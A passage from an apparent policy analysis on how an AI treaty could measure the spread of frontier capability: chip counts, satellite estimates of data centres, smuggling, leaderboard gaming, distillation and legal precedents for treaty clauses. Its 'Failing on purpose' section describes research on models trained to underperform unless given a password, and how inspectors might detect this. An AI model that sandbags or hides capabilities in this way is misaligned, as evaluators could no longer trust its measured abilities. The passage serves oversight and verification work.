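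The treaty would also have to set a time limit, because a state that trains for longer needs fewer chips. With a year instead of 90 days, about 8,000 H100s would be enough for 10^26 FLOP. The useful speed above also assumes 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's top speed. At the same utilisation, a developer using 8-bit numbers would need half as many chips.

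However, the table covers only the final training run. A state that had to do all its own experiments would need four to ten times as much chip time in total, based on the shares of computing that Denain and Wu found went to research.

### How the count changes with the scale

More than thirty states can probably train a model at 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), a study by Oxford researchers, maps where the big cloud companies keep their AI chips and sorts countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries host no public cloud AI chips. In 2025 the New York Times reported the Oxford group's finding that 32 countries had AI data centres.

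The 2024 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues maps where public cloud chips are located, but its categories don't translate directly into a state's ability to train a model. Chips it classes as more relevant to running models can still train one, though less efficiently. The census also leaves out government supercomputers and companies' private clusters, and a company in a Compute Desert can rent chips abroad. A training run of 10^24 FLOP needs only forty servers with eight H100s each, which many governments without a large cloud industry could buy.

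Fewer states could train a model at 10^26 FLOP, though nobody has published a reliable list. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a world stock of about 22 million. A state would therefore need only 0.15 per cent of the world's AI chips to complete such a run in 90 days, if it could devote all of those chips to the run.

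The US and China easily qualify. The shares in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* imply that about 18 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to other countries, which would be about 4 million H100-equivalents of that total. That would be enough for more than 120 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, but the chips are spread very unevenly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts about 5 per cent of the world's compute in Europe, mostly in the Nordic countries, so several European states probably qualify. Malaysia probably does too, because it hosts two of the few foreign sites that Epoch names among the world's large AI data centres.

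At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the count depends on whether a state's chips must all be at one site. The five largest known sites are all American, and the smallest of them has more than four times the 160,000 H100-equivalents required. Huawei's Horinger data center is among the largest in China but has only about 81,000. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. China as a whole had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, twelve times what the run needs.

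| Scale | Trained count | Territory count, 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | US, China, UAE and others | Probably more than 30 states |
| 10^26 FLOP | US, possibly China | US and China, probably Malaysia and several European states |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | US | US, plus China if a run may use several sites |

A single-site rule would thus leave China out at the largest scale, even though Horinger alone could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in six months. It is hard to imagine Washington accepting that conclusion, or Beijing objecting to it, if being counted brought extra restrictions. (If it brought a seat on the council, they would presumably swap arguments.)

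A country can also have enough chips and still play little part in frontier training. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* attributes nearly all the estimated compute used to train the frontier models in Epoch's database to the US and China. When developers from several countries produce a model together, Poleg divides its compute equally between them. That works for calculating shares, but a treaty has to count whole states, so drafters would need a rule for joint projects. This matters especially in the European Union, where a shared cluster could add either one or 27 to the count.

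The count could fall if the threshold rose with the size of the largest site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a state needed a site with at least a tenth of the record capacity to be counted, the threshold would now be about 147,500 H100-equivalents. No known Chinese site is likely to reach that, and the threshold would double by the middle of next year if the trend continued.

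### Estimating a data centre's capacity from outside

The chips in a large data centre produce so much heat that the cooling equipment is usually visible from space. Analysts at Epoch AI find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They look for cooling units, a row of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They then calculate the power available for computing:

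*IT power* = (*capacity of each cooling unit* × *number of units*) / *cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Analysts divide the IT power by the power each installed chip needs to get the number of chips. They infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying when the site opened.

A Google site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Modelling put the site's cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A local permit stated how much water the towers could handle, and converting that flow into cooling capacity gave almost exactly the same figure.

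Few Chinese sites have permits that outsiders can read, so Horinger is a better test of what a treaty body could do. Cottier and Bye had high-resolution images of the campus's three zones. They excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. In the other two, they found four apparently complete buildings with a combined IT capacity of 286 MW. They judged that three of the four were operating, partly because the images showed water vapour over the towers and coloured smears on the fans, a sign that the fans were turning.

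Epoch then reduced the power by about a quarter because the local area reported that 76 per cent of its server racks were occupied. It also assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them. These steps gave an estimate of 170 MW in operation, about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips (each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100) and 8,000 chips of an older type.

The estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents has a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The interval is wide, but the estimate is good enough for this count because the whole interval lies above the 32,000 needed for 10^26 FLOP and below the 160,000 needed for 5 × 10^26. A treaty body will eventually have difficulty classifying a site because its interval includes the threshold.

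Epoch AI finds that the method's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, although Epoch has not seen errors that large in cases it could check. Those checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted it using the same reference data.

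Mistakes about the type of equipment can be worse. Epoch's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistically high for a building of that size. Its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

A treaty body could also trace where the chips went. Company filings and analysts' reports show roughly how many the main manufacturers sold, and customs records show which countries imported them. ChinaTalk has estimated China's total computing capacity in two ways. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips from every source it can identify, while a companion article works backwards from the computing that Chinese developers need to train and serve their models. If methods with different weaknesses produce similar totals,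 a sceptical government has less reason to dispute them.

### What outsiders miss

Epoch's data centre database covered 99 sites in early December 2026, with about 46 per cent of the world's AI compute. The 90 per cent interval for that share is 30 to 79 per cent, so it is uncertain how much compute the database misses. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an older database that has more than 500 entries but covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity in March 2025.

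Coverage is worst for China, where a treaty would need it most. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch's data as lower bounds because so little about China's computing infrastructure is public. Pilz and colleagues also remove the names of Chinese clusters and round their sizes to one significant figure. They do this for a good reason, to protect their sources, but another government cannot check a cluster listed without a name or address. Such evidence could prompt an inspection but would be a poor basis for determining whether a state can train at a given scale.

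Epoch AI warns that it can easily miss data centres below 100 MW. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 27 to 67 MW, so it could miss a site large enough for one. At 10^24 FLOP, the chips need less than 1 MW and would fit in an ordinary office building. Satellites are therefore good at finding sites for the very largest runs, which only one or two countries can carry out, but much less useful at the scales where the number of states able to train models is changing.

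More efficient chips will make this worse for any fixed threshold. If the power needed per H100-equivalent halved again, a 10^26 FLOP training run would need about 13 MW.

A developer can also spread a run over several sites. Five data centres with 32,000 chips each could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP if the connections between them were fast enough, but satellite images cannot show whether the centres are training the same model. Epoch generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. This rule is reasonable for a database, but in a treaty it would give states a reason to place buildings just over 10 kilometres apart.

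Satellites also don't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, and contracts for particular sites are often secret. Without those contracts, a treaty body would struggle to estimate the access count, though it could still estimate the territory count.

Counting a country's legal chip purchases misses the chips smuggled into it. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch guesses 25 per cent but considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Trade statistics give some independent evidence. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China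 recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

This uncertainty hardly affects whether China belongs in the count, since China is far above 32,000 H100-equivalents at either end of the interval, but it matters more for a small state. Press reports describe one cloud company that had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find at its sites. Epoch estimates that the missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. One shipment of that size could take a country from having no chips to having more than three times the number needed for 10^26 FLOP, and the treaty body might learn of it years later.

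Domestic Chinese chips are another gap, though a smaller one for now. Epoch AI's sales estimates cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not China's other chip designers. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That is still a lot for this count, since Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910Cs by the end of March, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s.

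To find hidden chips, Scher and colleagues would add mandatory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence work and inspections on demand. The reporting and inspections would work mainly in states that have joined the treaty. A diffusion trigger would usually be counting states outside it, and for those the parties would have to depend on tracking imports and electricity use, and on intelligence work.

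### Staff, data and supply

A state that owns 32,000 chips still needs experienced engineers to train a frontier model with them, because large runs fail in ways that take experience to fix. Such engineers are harder to find than funding. Wang, in Freedom Frequency, describes how American companies attract researchers from China and elsewhere with higher pay, more compute and talented colleagues. A Gulf state can offer the pay and the compute, but it may take years to assemble a team. If a state's researchers move to California, it can become less able to train frontier models even as its chip count rises.

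Training data is harder to assess from outside than chips or staff. Much of the text is public, so a newcomer can collect it, but leading companies also pay for material that nobody else has. A state could train a model at 10^26 FLOP on poor data and end up with one much weaker than others of that scale, but the trained count would still include that state.

Chip supply is perhaps the largest omission from the count. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. AI chips last only a few years in practice, so a state that imports them could qualify today and drop out of the count by 2030 if foreign governments stop sales.

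No state meets a strict standard of independence. The US needs Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. China has its own chip designers, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Epoch calculates that Huawei's output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory that year as China supplied. A count that is always zero is no use as a trigger, so the parties would need a weaker test, such as whether a state could complete the training run with the chips it has now.

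Rented chips are even easier to cut off. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a South China Morning Post estimate that Chinese use of foreign cloud services is equivalent to 1 million H100s this year and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In November, the US government moved to block Chinese companies from using chips in other countries, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

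American dominance of the market makes this kind of pressure effective. The World Bank estimates that the US accounts for 87 per cent of the world's cloud computing exports, and according to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The US could remove many states from an access count with one regulation and restore them with another. That is a strong reason not to let rented chips alone trigger a lasting change in the treaty.

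### Lessons from nuclear latency

Political scientists have faced a similar problem in counting the states that could build a nuclear weapon, an ability they call nuclear latency. Their indices differ mainly in what they accept as evidence of it.

In a 2007 study of why states seek nuclear weapons, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke scored each country from zero to seven, giving one point each for uranium deposits, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear scientists and engineers, specialists in electronics or explosives, nitric acid production, and sufficient electricity. The score measures a country's general industrial and scientific resources.

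Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach looked for particular facilities instead. Their 2015 dataset lists plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, since making this material is usually the hardest part of a nuclear weapons programme. They found that 31 countries developed this ability between 1939 and 2012, and that ten of them went on to acquire weapons.

The two approaches can give opposite results for the same country. A country with uranium mines, good universities and a large chemical industry can score close to seven without ever having built an enrichment plant, and Fuhrmann and Tkach would then leave it out. The totals also differ. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach's total of 31 covers more than seventy years and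 includes countries such as Iraq and Libya that later lost or gave up their plants, so their count for any single year is lower.

In 2020 Bradley Smith and William Spaniel tried to find a less arbitrary method than adding up points. They estimated each country's nuclear proficiency from many indicators, using a statistical method related to the one behind the ECI. Their method gives easy achievements less weight than hard ones and every score a margin of error. This is better for research, but a treaty body would still have to decide what score a state needs to count as able, and no government would accept that decision without asking how the model weighted its laboratories.

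For AI, an index of engineers, electricity and universities would rank Germany and Japan near the top, although Pilz and colleagues found that both had only a marginal share of the world's GPU cluster performance in 2025. A list of sites with enough chips to train at a given scale would be cruder, but disputes over it would be easier to settle because people can photograph or visit a site.

Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran calculated a breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one weapon, rather than using an index or a yes-or-no list. They designed the limits to keep it at a year or more. A treaty on AI could use the chip formula in the same way. On Epoch's central estimate, Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days and one of 5 × 10^26 in about 180. The parties could compare those times with how quickly they could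 respond, instead of arguing over whether 90 days was the right limit. Iran's breakout time did not include the further work of building a bomb, and a run time calculated from chips would similarly not account for whether anyone in the country knew how to use them.

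## Concealment, manipulation and distillation

In its estimate for Horinger, Epoch assumes that Huawei built the cooling towers to cool chips, not to mislead observers. This is a safe assumption while the estimate has no legal consequences. Under a treaty with a diffusion trigger, governments and companies would have reasons to distort all four measures.

### Who gains from a false reading

The trigger's legal effect determines whether a state wants to exaggerate or hide spread. The table assumes a lifting clause that ends limits on training and chip sales, and a tightening clause that imposes inspections and lower ceilings.

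| State | Under a lifting clause | Under a tightening clause |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Exaggerates spread if it expects to win a renewed race, plays it down if the limits protect its lead | Exaggerates spread if the new controls fall mainly on others, plays it down if they also bind its own companies |
| Follower | Exaggerates its ability, to escape the limits | Hides its ability, to avoid the controls |
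| Third state outside the treaty | Exaggerates its ability, to be able to buy chips | Hides its ability, to avoid sanctions |

Companies that sell models want to look strong whatever the treaty says. Under a tightening clause, Moonshot would have to persuade customers that its new model was excellent while persuading inspectors that the same model was mediocre, which would be hard. A state laboratory has no customers, so it could pretend to be weak without losing sales.

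### Taking the test many times

The cheapest way to raise a score is to enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta did this on Arena, the voting site then called Chatbot Arena. In the run-up to the release of Llama 4 in 2025, it tested 27 anonymous versions, or 43 including those on the site's separate ranking for images, as Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Google tested ten, and academic laboratories none. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.)

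Taking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical, because every score contains some random error and the best one probably had a lucky error. On average, the best of two identical copies gains 0.56 standard errors, the best of ten gains 1.5 and the best of 27 gains about 2. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with intervals of about 20 points each way. If these are 95 per cent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 copies would gain about 22 points, roughly half of the American lead that Stanford reported in March 2026.

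LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two intervals overlap and that the difference is therefore ordinary noise. It estimated the gain from 50 tests at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. The simulation is the weakest part of the study, which in one place gives the gain as about 100 points for ten versions and in another as about 50 points for 20 versions.

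LMArena is right about the noise, but noise lets developers raise their scores by testing repeatedly, and fresh votes remove that gain only if the treaty body waits for them. Fresh votes also don't remove real differences between versions. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena thinks it is good that developers can find their best version this way, but a treaty body would need to know whether that version was better in general or only better at pleasing the site's visitors.

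A developer can also train a model for a known test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in the style of Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that an AI grades ArenaHard, so the result doesn't carry over to human votes, but it is still a clear example of over-fitting.

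Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every score permanently and let each company test at most three versions at once. Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, partly meet these proposals. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use or will be able to use within two weeks, and a company that enters a model early must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Companies may still test several anonymous versions. A treaty body could be stricter by accepting only one declared version of each model and keeping every result on record.

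### Secret tests

Secret tests are the obvious defence against this kind of training. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private test sets "to prevent gaming", and in the October version of its index, tests with private questions or answers made up 60 per cent of the weight. The firm reports that the best open-weight model's shortfall grew from 3 points to 12 with that version. Over-fitting to public tests could explain the jump, but so could harder tasks, and the firm changed the tasks at the same time.

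Test questions stay secret only if the developer never receives them. When evaluators test a closed model over the internet, they send the questions to the developer's servers. To keep the questions secret, the treaty body would have to run the model on machines the developer doesn't control, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is easy with an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed one would have to hand over the model itself, its most valuable secret. A compromise would be to test the model in the developer's data centre with inspectors present and outside connections cut.

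### Failing on purpose

A developer that wants a low score can supply its model at a low effort setting, so that it reasons only briefly before answering. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the October index at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, a difference nearly twice the 12-point gap between open and closed models. The treaty body can insist on maximum effort if it can afford the tests, which cost about ten times as much per task as at low effort.

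Training a model to underperform is harder to detect. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and other researchers trained models to do a task badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability. Inspectors could try the same, but they would need examples of the task done well and permission to retrain the model. For the most advanced skills, perhaps only the company could provide such examples.

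A high score is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a low score may still be capable. Under a tightening clause, inspectors should compare scores with training compute. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP scores like one trained with 10^24, they should examine it further, although its developer may just have wasted compute, as Grok 4's probably did.

### Unreleased models

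On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the Artificial Analysis index with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5, although only selected users had access to it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). These first users were cyber defenders (Levytam, *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking*, 2026). Google had restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon in the same way when it introduced that model a month earlier (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

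Whether Carbon belonged to the public frontier depends on what "released" means. Including it changes the American score by only one point. Outsiders knew about Carbon because Google let a testing firm score it, which a developer that wanted to conceal a model would not do.

If *h*ₗ is how far the leader's best secret model exceeds its best public one, and *h*_f is the same quantity for the follower, then

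*true gap* = *public gap* + *h*ₗ − *h*_f.

If the leader kept each new model secret for three months, it would hide about three to seven ECI points of progress, since the frontier has recently risen by 1.1 to 2.2 points a month. A true lead of ten points would then look like one of three to seven, which could count as parity under a five-point margin. If a follower hid its best model, the gap would look too wide. More testing doesn't correct these errors, because they come from missing models rather than noise. The leader can also delay a release until after a determination.

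A company that holds models back loses sales, but it can still use them for its own research. To counter this, the treaty should require members to declare in confidence every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and to let inspectors test it on site. The clause should date a model from the end of training, not from its release. If a large cluster's owner declared nothing for three months, inspectors could then ask what the cluster had been used for.

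To assess developers outside the treaty, the parties would have only public models and intelligence reports. The best public models give a lower bound on what developers can do, so they can prove that somebody has reached a fixed level of capability, but not that a gap has closed.

### Timing releases, hiding costs and moving chips

The open-weight measure is even easier to manipulate. Publishing weights costs almost nothing, and delaying publication lowers the measure at once. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, with 46 points, before Moonshot had published the weights. The best downloadable models scored 32. Open models therefore trailed the leader by 12 or 26 points, depending on whether a promised release counts.

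Unannounced measurement dates would make it harder to time a release, but a company can still choose never to publish. To stop members from escaping the limits by publishing weights, a clause that lifts the limits could exclude weights released by members' own developers, though a clause that tightens the limits should still count them.

A developer can make a capability appear to need less compute by leaving some of the training out of its declaration. Auditors can check the declaration against electricity records. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.8 gigawatt-hours, before cooling. If the site used ten times as much, the developer would have to explain the difference, but it could say that the power went to failed experiments or to serving customers. Records from the chips might show where the power went, but the developer keeps those too. The audit therefore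 gives a reliable maximum for the compute used in the final run, but a much less reliable estimate of the actual amount.

A state that wants to avoid being counted can divide its chips among small buildings, put them in a neighbour's territory or buy them through a shell company. A government that wants a higher count can create the spread itself by equipping friendly states. The 3,200 H100s needed to train a model with 10^25 FLOP in 90 days cost about $100 million at 2025 prices, so equipping three states would cost about $300 million. The government could also build decoy buildings, because water vapour and turning fans show that cooling equipment is running even if there are no chips inside.

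Inspections and a register that tracks each chip from the factory would detect much of this among members. The parties could also agree not to count chips that a member had supplied. Neither remedy would cover chips that changed hands before the register began, or states that refuse inspectors.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can raise scores a great deal on some tests and only slightly on others. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, when trained on questions and answers alone, scored 3 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training it on the written reasoning of American commercial models raised this to between 52 and 55 per cent. On MATH, a harder test, the same change raised the score only from 11 per cent to between 12 and 16.

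In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and says they reached the models through resellers who disguised where the requests came from, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

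China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation groundless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but had made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. Prominent American developers were also borrowing from Chinese labs by building products on their open models, as Hsiao (2026) noted in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

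In their advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both models first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, though a treaty body would need dates before it could use such evidence.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the data obtained through distillation. Such data is cheap. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimated Moonshot's and MiniMax's share at 150 to 400 billion tokens. At $20 per million tokens, Google's standard price for Gemini 4 Carbon's output, those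 tokens would cost $3 million to $8 million. Producing equally good data without the leader's models could cost far more, since American companies spend billions on data. A cost trigger would therefore have to specify whether a newcomer can buy the leader's outputs.

### How much of the catch-up it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

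The sceptics' best argument is that most of the large gains now come from reinforcement learning, as Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argued in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Another model's outputs can prepare a model for this stage but can't replace its own attempts at the tasks. DeepSeek showed in its original R1 paper that a model could learn to reason this way without any examples from elsewhere, though less efficiently. Beren also thinks Chinese experts could write the training data if American models became unavailable. Zyphra distils models itself, so Beren knows the technique but has an interest in defending it.

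Nathan Lambert of Interconnects thinks distillation is useful but becoming less important. Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough tokens that they could meaningfully improve a model, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3, an American open model Lambert worked on, had 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. Lambert judged from the timing, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that Anthropic's Fable 5 had probably had no effect on Kimi K3. The agencies later asserted that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data to train it. Anthropic's and Moonshot's records could show who is right, but neither company is neutral.

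If developers improved mainly by copying their rivals, a stronger rival should predict a better next model. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found no evidence of this after controlling for the quality of the developer's previous model. Developers did improve most at the skills in which they lagged, but their own weakness explained this more than a rival's strength did. The study doesn't single out Chinese companies, so it is only weak statistical evidence against the American view.

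Distillation probably explains part of the catch-up, and a larger share of it in skills that are new to the follower. Nobody has published a measurement that would justify stating that share as a percentage in a treaty. Gan's 81 per cent covers every form of diffusion, not just distillation.

### Should borrowed capability count as diffusion?

One reason to count capability gained through distillation is that the follower keeps it. Reuters describes a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. OpenAI could have closed the team's account the next day, and the examples would have been just as useful. The resulting model's skills are also as useful to an attacker as the same skills gained another way.

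All developers also build on others' work. Epoch AI points out that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google. If models that depended on the leader's work were disqualified, hardly any follower's model would count. The leader could also block a lifting clause by alleging distillation whenever a follower caught up, and its own companies would hold most of the evidence.

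A ceiling on training becomes futile only when someone can exceed it without help. A follower that needs the leader's outputs may stall once the leader stops producing better ones, and the leader may also be able to cut off access to them. Chow reported that Washington was already debating in July how tightly to control access to frontier American models. Interconnects doubts that a full cut-off is possible while companies sell access to their best models. It also notes that a student model can sometimes overtake its teacher, as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Opus model that had helped to train it.

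Distillation may also raise scores more than it raises ability. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that imitation is known to break down on long tasks, even when benchmark scores are good. This could explain why AISI found GLM-5.2 further behind on a long simulated attack than on short exercises, but so could Z.ai's smaller supply of chips. Finally, counting capability obtained through fraudulent accounts would reward the fraud.

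Whether to count capability gained through distillation depends on the treaty clause, as it does with open-weight models. A clause about misuse should count it, but before a clause lifts a ceiling or admits a state to the council as a producer, the parties should want evidence that the follower can keep advancing on its own.

### Testing for independence

Traces of the teacher model are not enough to show how much a model's capability depends on distillation. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues propose measuring the degree of distillation partly by testing whether a model misidentifies itself. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's reasoning. But a developer can remove the teacher's name from the training data, and a model that still uses the name might have performed just as well without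 the teacher's examples.

Another approach is to give a model the start of a solution and see whether it can finish the rest. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), distilled models with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71 per cent of the time, and those with 4 billion succeeded 92 per cent of the time. A frontier model has hundreds of times more parameters, so it would probably pass however much its developer had copied.

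A better test is to have the follower repeat the later stages of training without the leader's outputs. Under supervision, it would start from the same pre-trained model and use only data from its own experts and models. If the new version did about as well on long tasks kept secret from the follower, the follower would not have needed the leader's outputs for those stages. The test would cost a fraction of what a full training run costs. It can't remove outputs that the model absorbed during pre-training, since the web now contains many of them, and even a good result wouldn't show that the follower can go beyond its present level.

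To find evidence that a follower can go beyond what it copied from the leader, the parties could look for tasks that the follower's model can do and none of the leader's released models can. The follower can't have copied those skills from the leader unless it had secret access to an unreleased model. Finding no such tasks would prove little, because a follower that developed its model independently might still be behind the leader.

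Both tests work only if the follower cooperates and does its best, which it would have reason to do under a lifting clause. Under a tightening clause, the follower would rather fail, but the parties wouldn't need to test for independence in that case, because borrowed capability should count anyway.

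## Writing the measure into a treaty clause

Even a measure that states cannot easily distort has no legal force until a treaty specifies who takes the measurement and what consequences follow. No AI agreement does this yet, but trade, environmental and development rules have tied obligations to national statistics for decades. The three rules below all depend on how far a country has developed, but they differ in how much they leave open to dispute once the number is known.

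| | WTO export subsidies | Montreal Protocol, Article 5 | UN least developed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | At least 3.25% of world trade in a product for two consecutive calendar years | Under 0.3 kg a year per person of certain ozone-depleting chemicals | Thresholds for two of three criteria at two successive reviews, three years apart |
| Legal effect | The country must phase out export subsidies on that product | The country may comply ten years late | The country leaves the category and loses its benefits |
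| Who supplies the data | The country, or the WTO Secretariat if any member asks | The country | UN agencies and the country |
| Who decides | Nobody; the notification or calculation is enough | The Meeting of the Parties | The General Assembly, on a committee's advice |
| Delay | Two years, or eight for the poorest members | No fixed period for a country that later exceeds the limit | Three years, sometimes much longer |

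### A share of world trade

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on subsidies gave developing countries extra time to end their export subsidies, but less time for products in which they had become competitive. Under the agreement, a country is competitive in a product once its exports have made up at least 3.25 per cent of world trade in that product for two calendar years in a row.

Either the country notifies the WTO that it has passed the threshold, or the Secretariat does the calculation at any member's request. A WTO guide (2011) describes these notifications as voluntary, and a country gains little by announcing that it must give up a subsidy. The second route matters more because rival exporters have a strong incentive to use it. An AI treaty should likewise let any party demand a measurement, because follower countries would keep quiet about their progress if a clause tightened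 controls.

No committee votes on whether the country should lose its subsidies. Members who disagree can use the WTO's ordinary dispute procedure.

The most awkward word in the rule is "product", which the agreement defines as a "section heading" of the Harmonized System, the international customs classification. The guide calls this definition very broad. One section covers all textiles, from raw silk to used clothing, so a country could sell a tenth of the world's shirts and still be under 3.25 per cent for the section. Similarly, an AI system with a dangerous skill can still score low on a general index.

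The rule is also slow. If a country's share passes 3.25 per cent in January, it must stay at that level for two years before the rule applies, and the country then has two more years to remove the subsidies. The process takes four years, or ten for the poorest members, even if nobody objects.

### Consumption per person

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under *Article 5* (UN Environment Programme Ozone Secretariat), a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of them per person a year could delay compliance by ten years. Countries could qualify when they joined or at any time until 1 January 1999.

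The parties used the number to decide some cases quickly. In the Secretariat's *Decision V/4*, from 1993, they left Cyprus, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates out of the group because each used more than 0.3 kilograms. They let in Bahrain and Malta based on figures the two countries had supplied.

But a country also had to be "developing", and the parties followed advice not to define that word. They would consider each application individually, according to the Secretariat's *Decision IV/7*. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat records that when the parties accepted South Africa, they noted that it had used less than 0.3 kilograms per person and had promised not to return to the chemicals it had phased out or ask for certain funding. A precise number does little to prevent bargaining if the clause also contains a vague term, as "state able to train" could become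 in an AI treaty.

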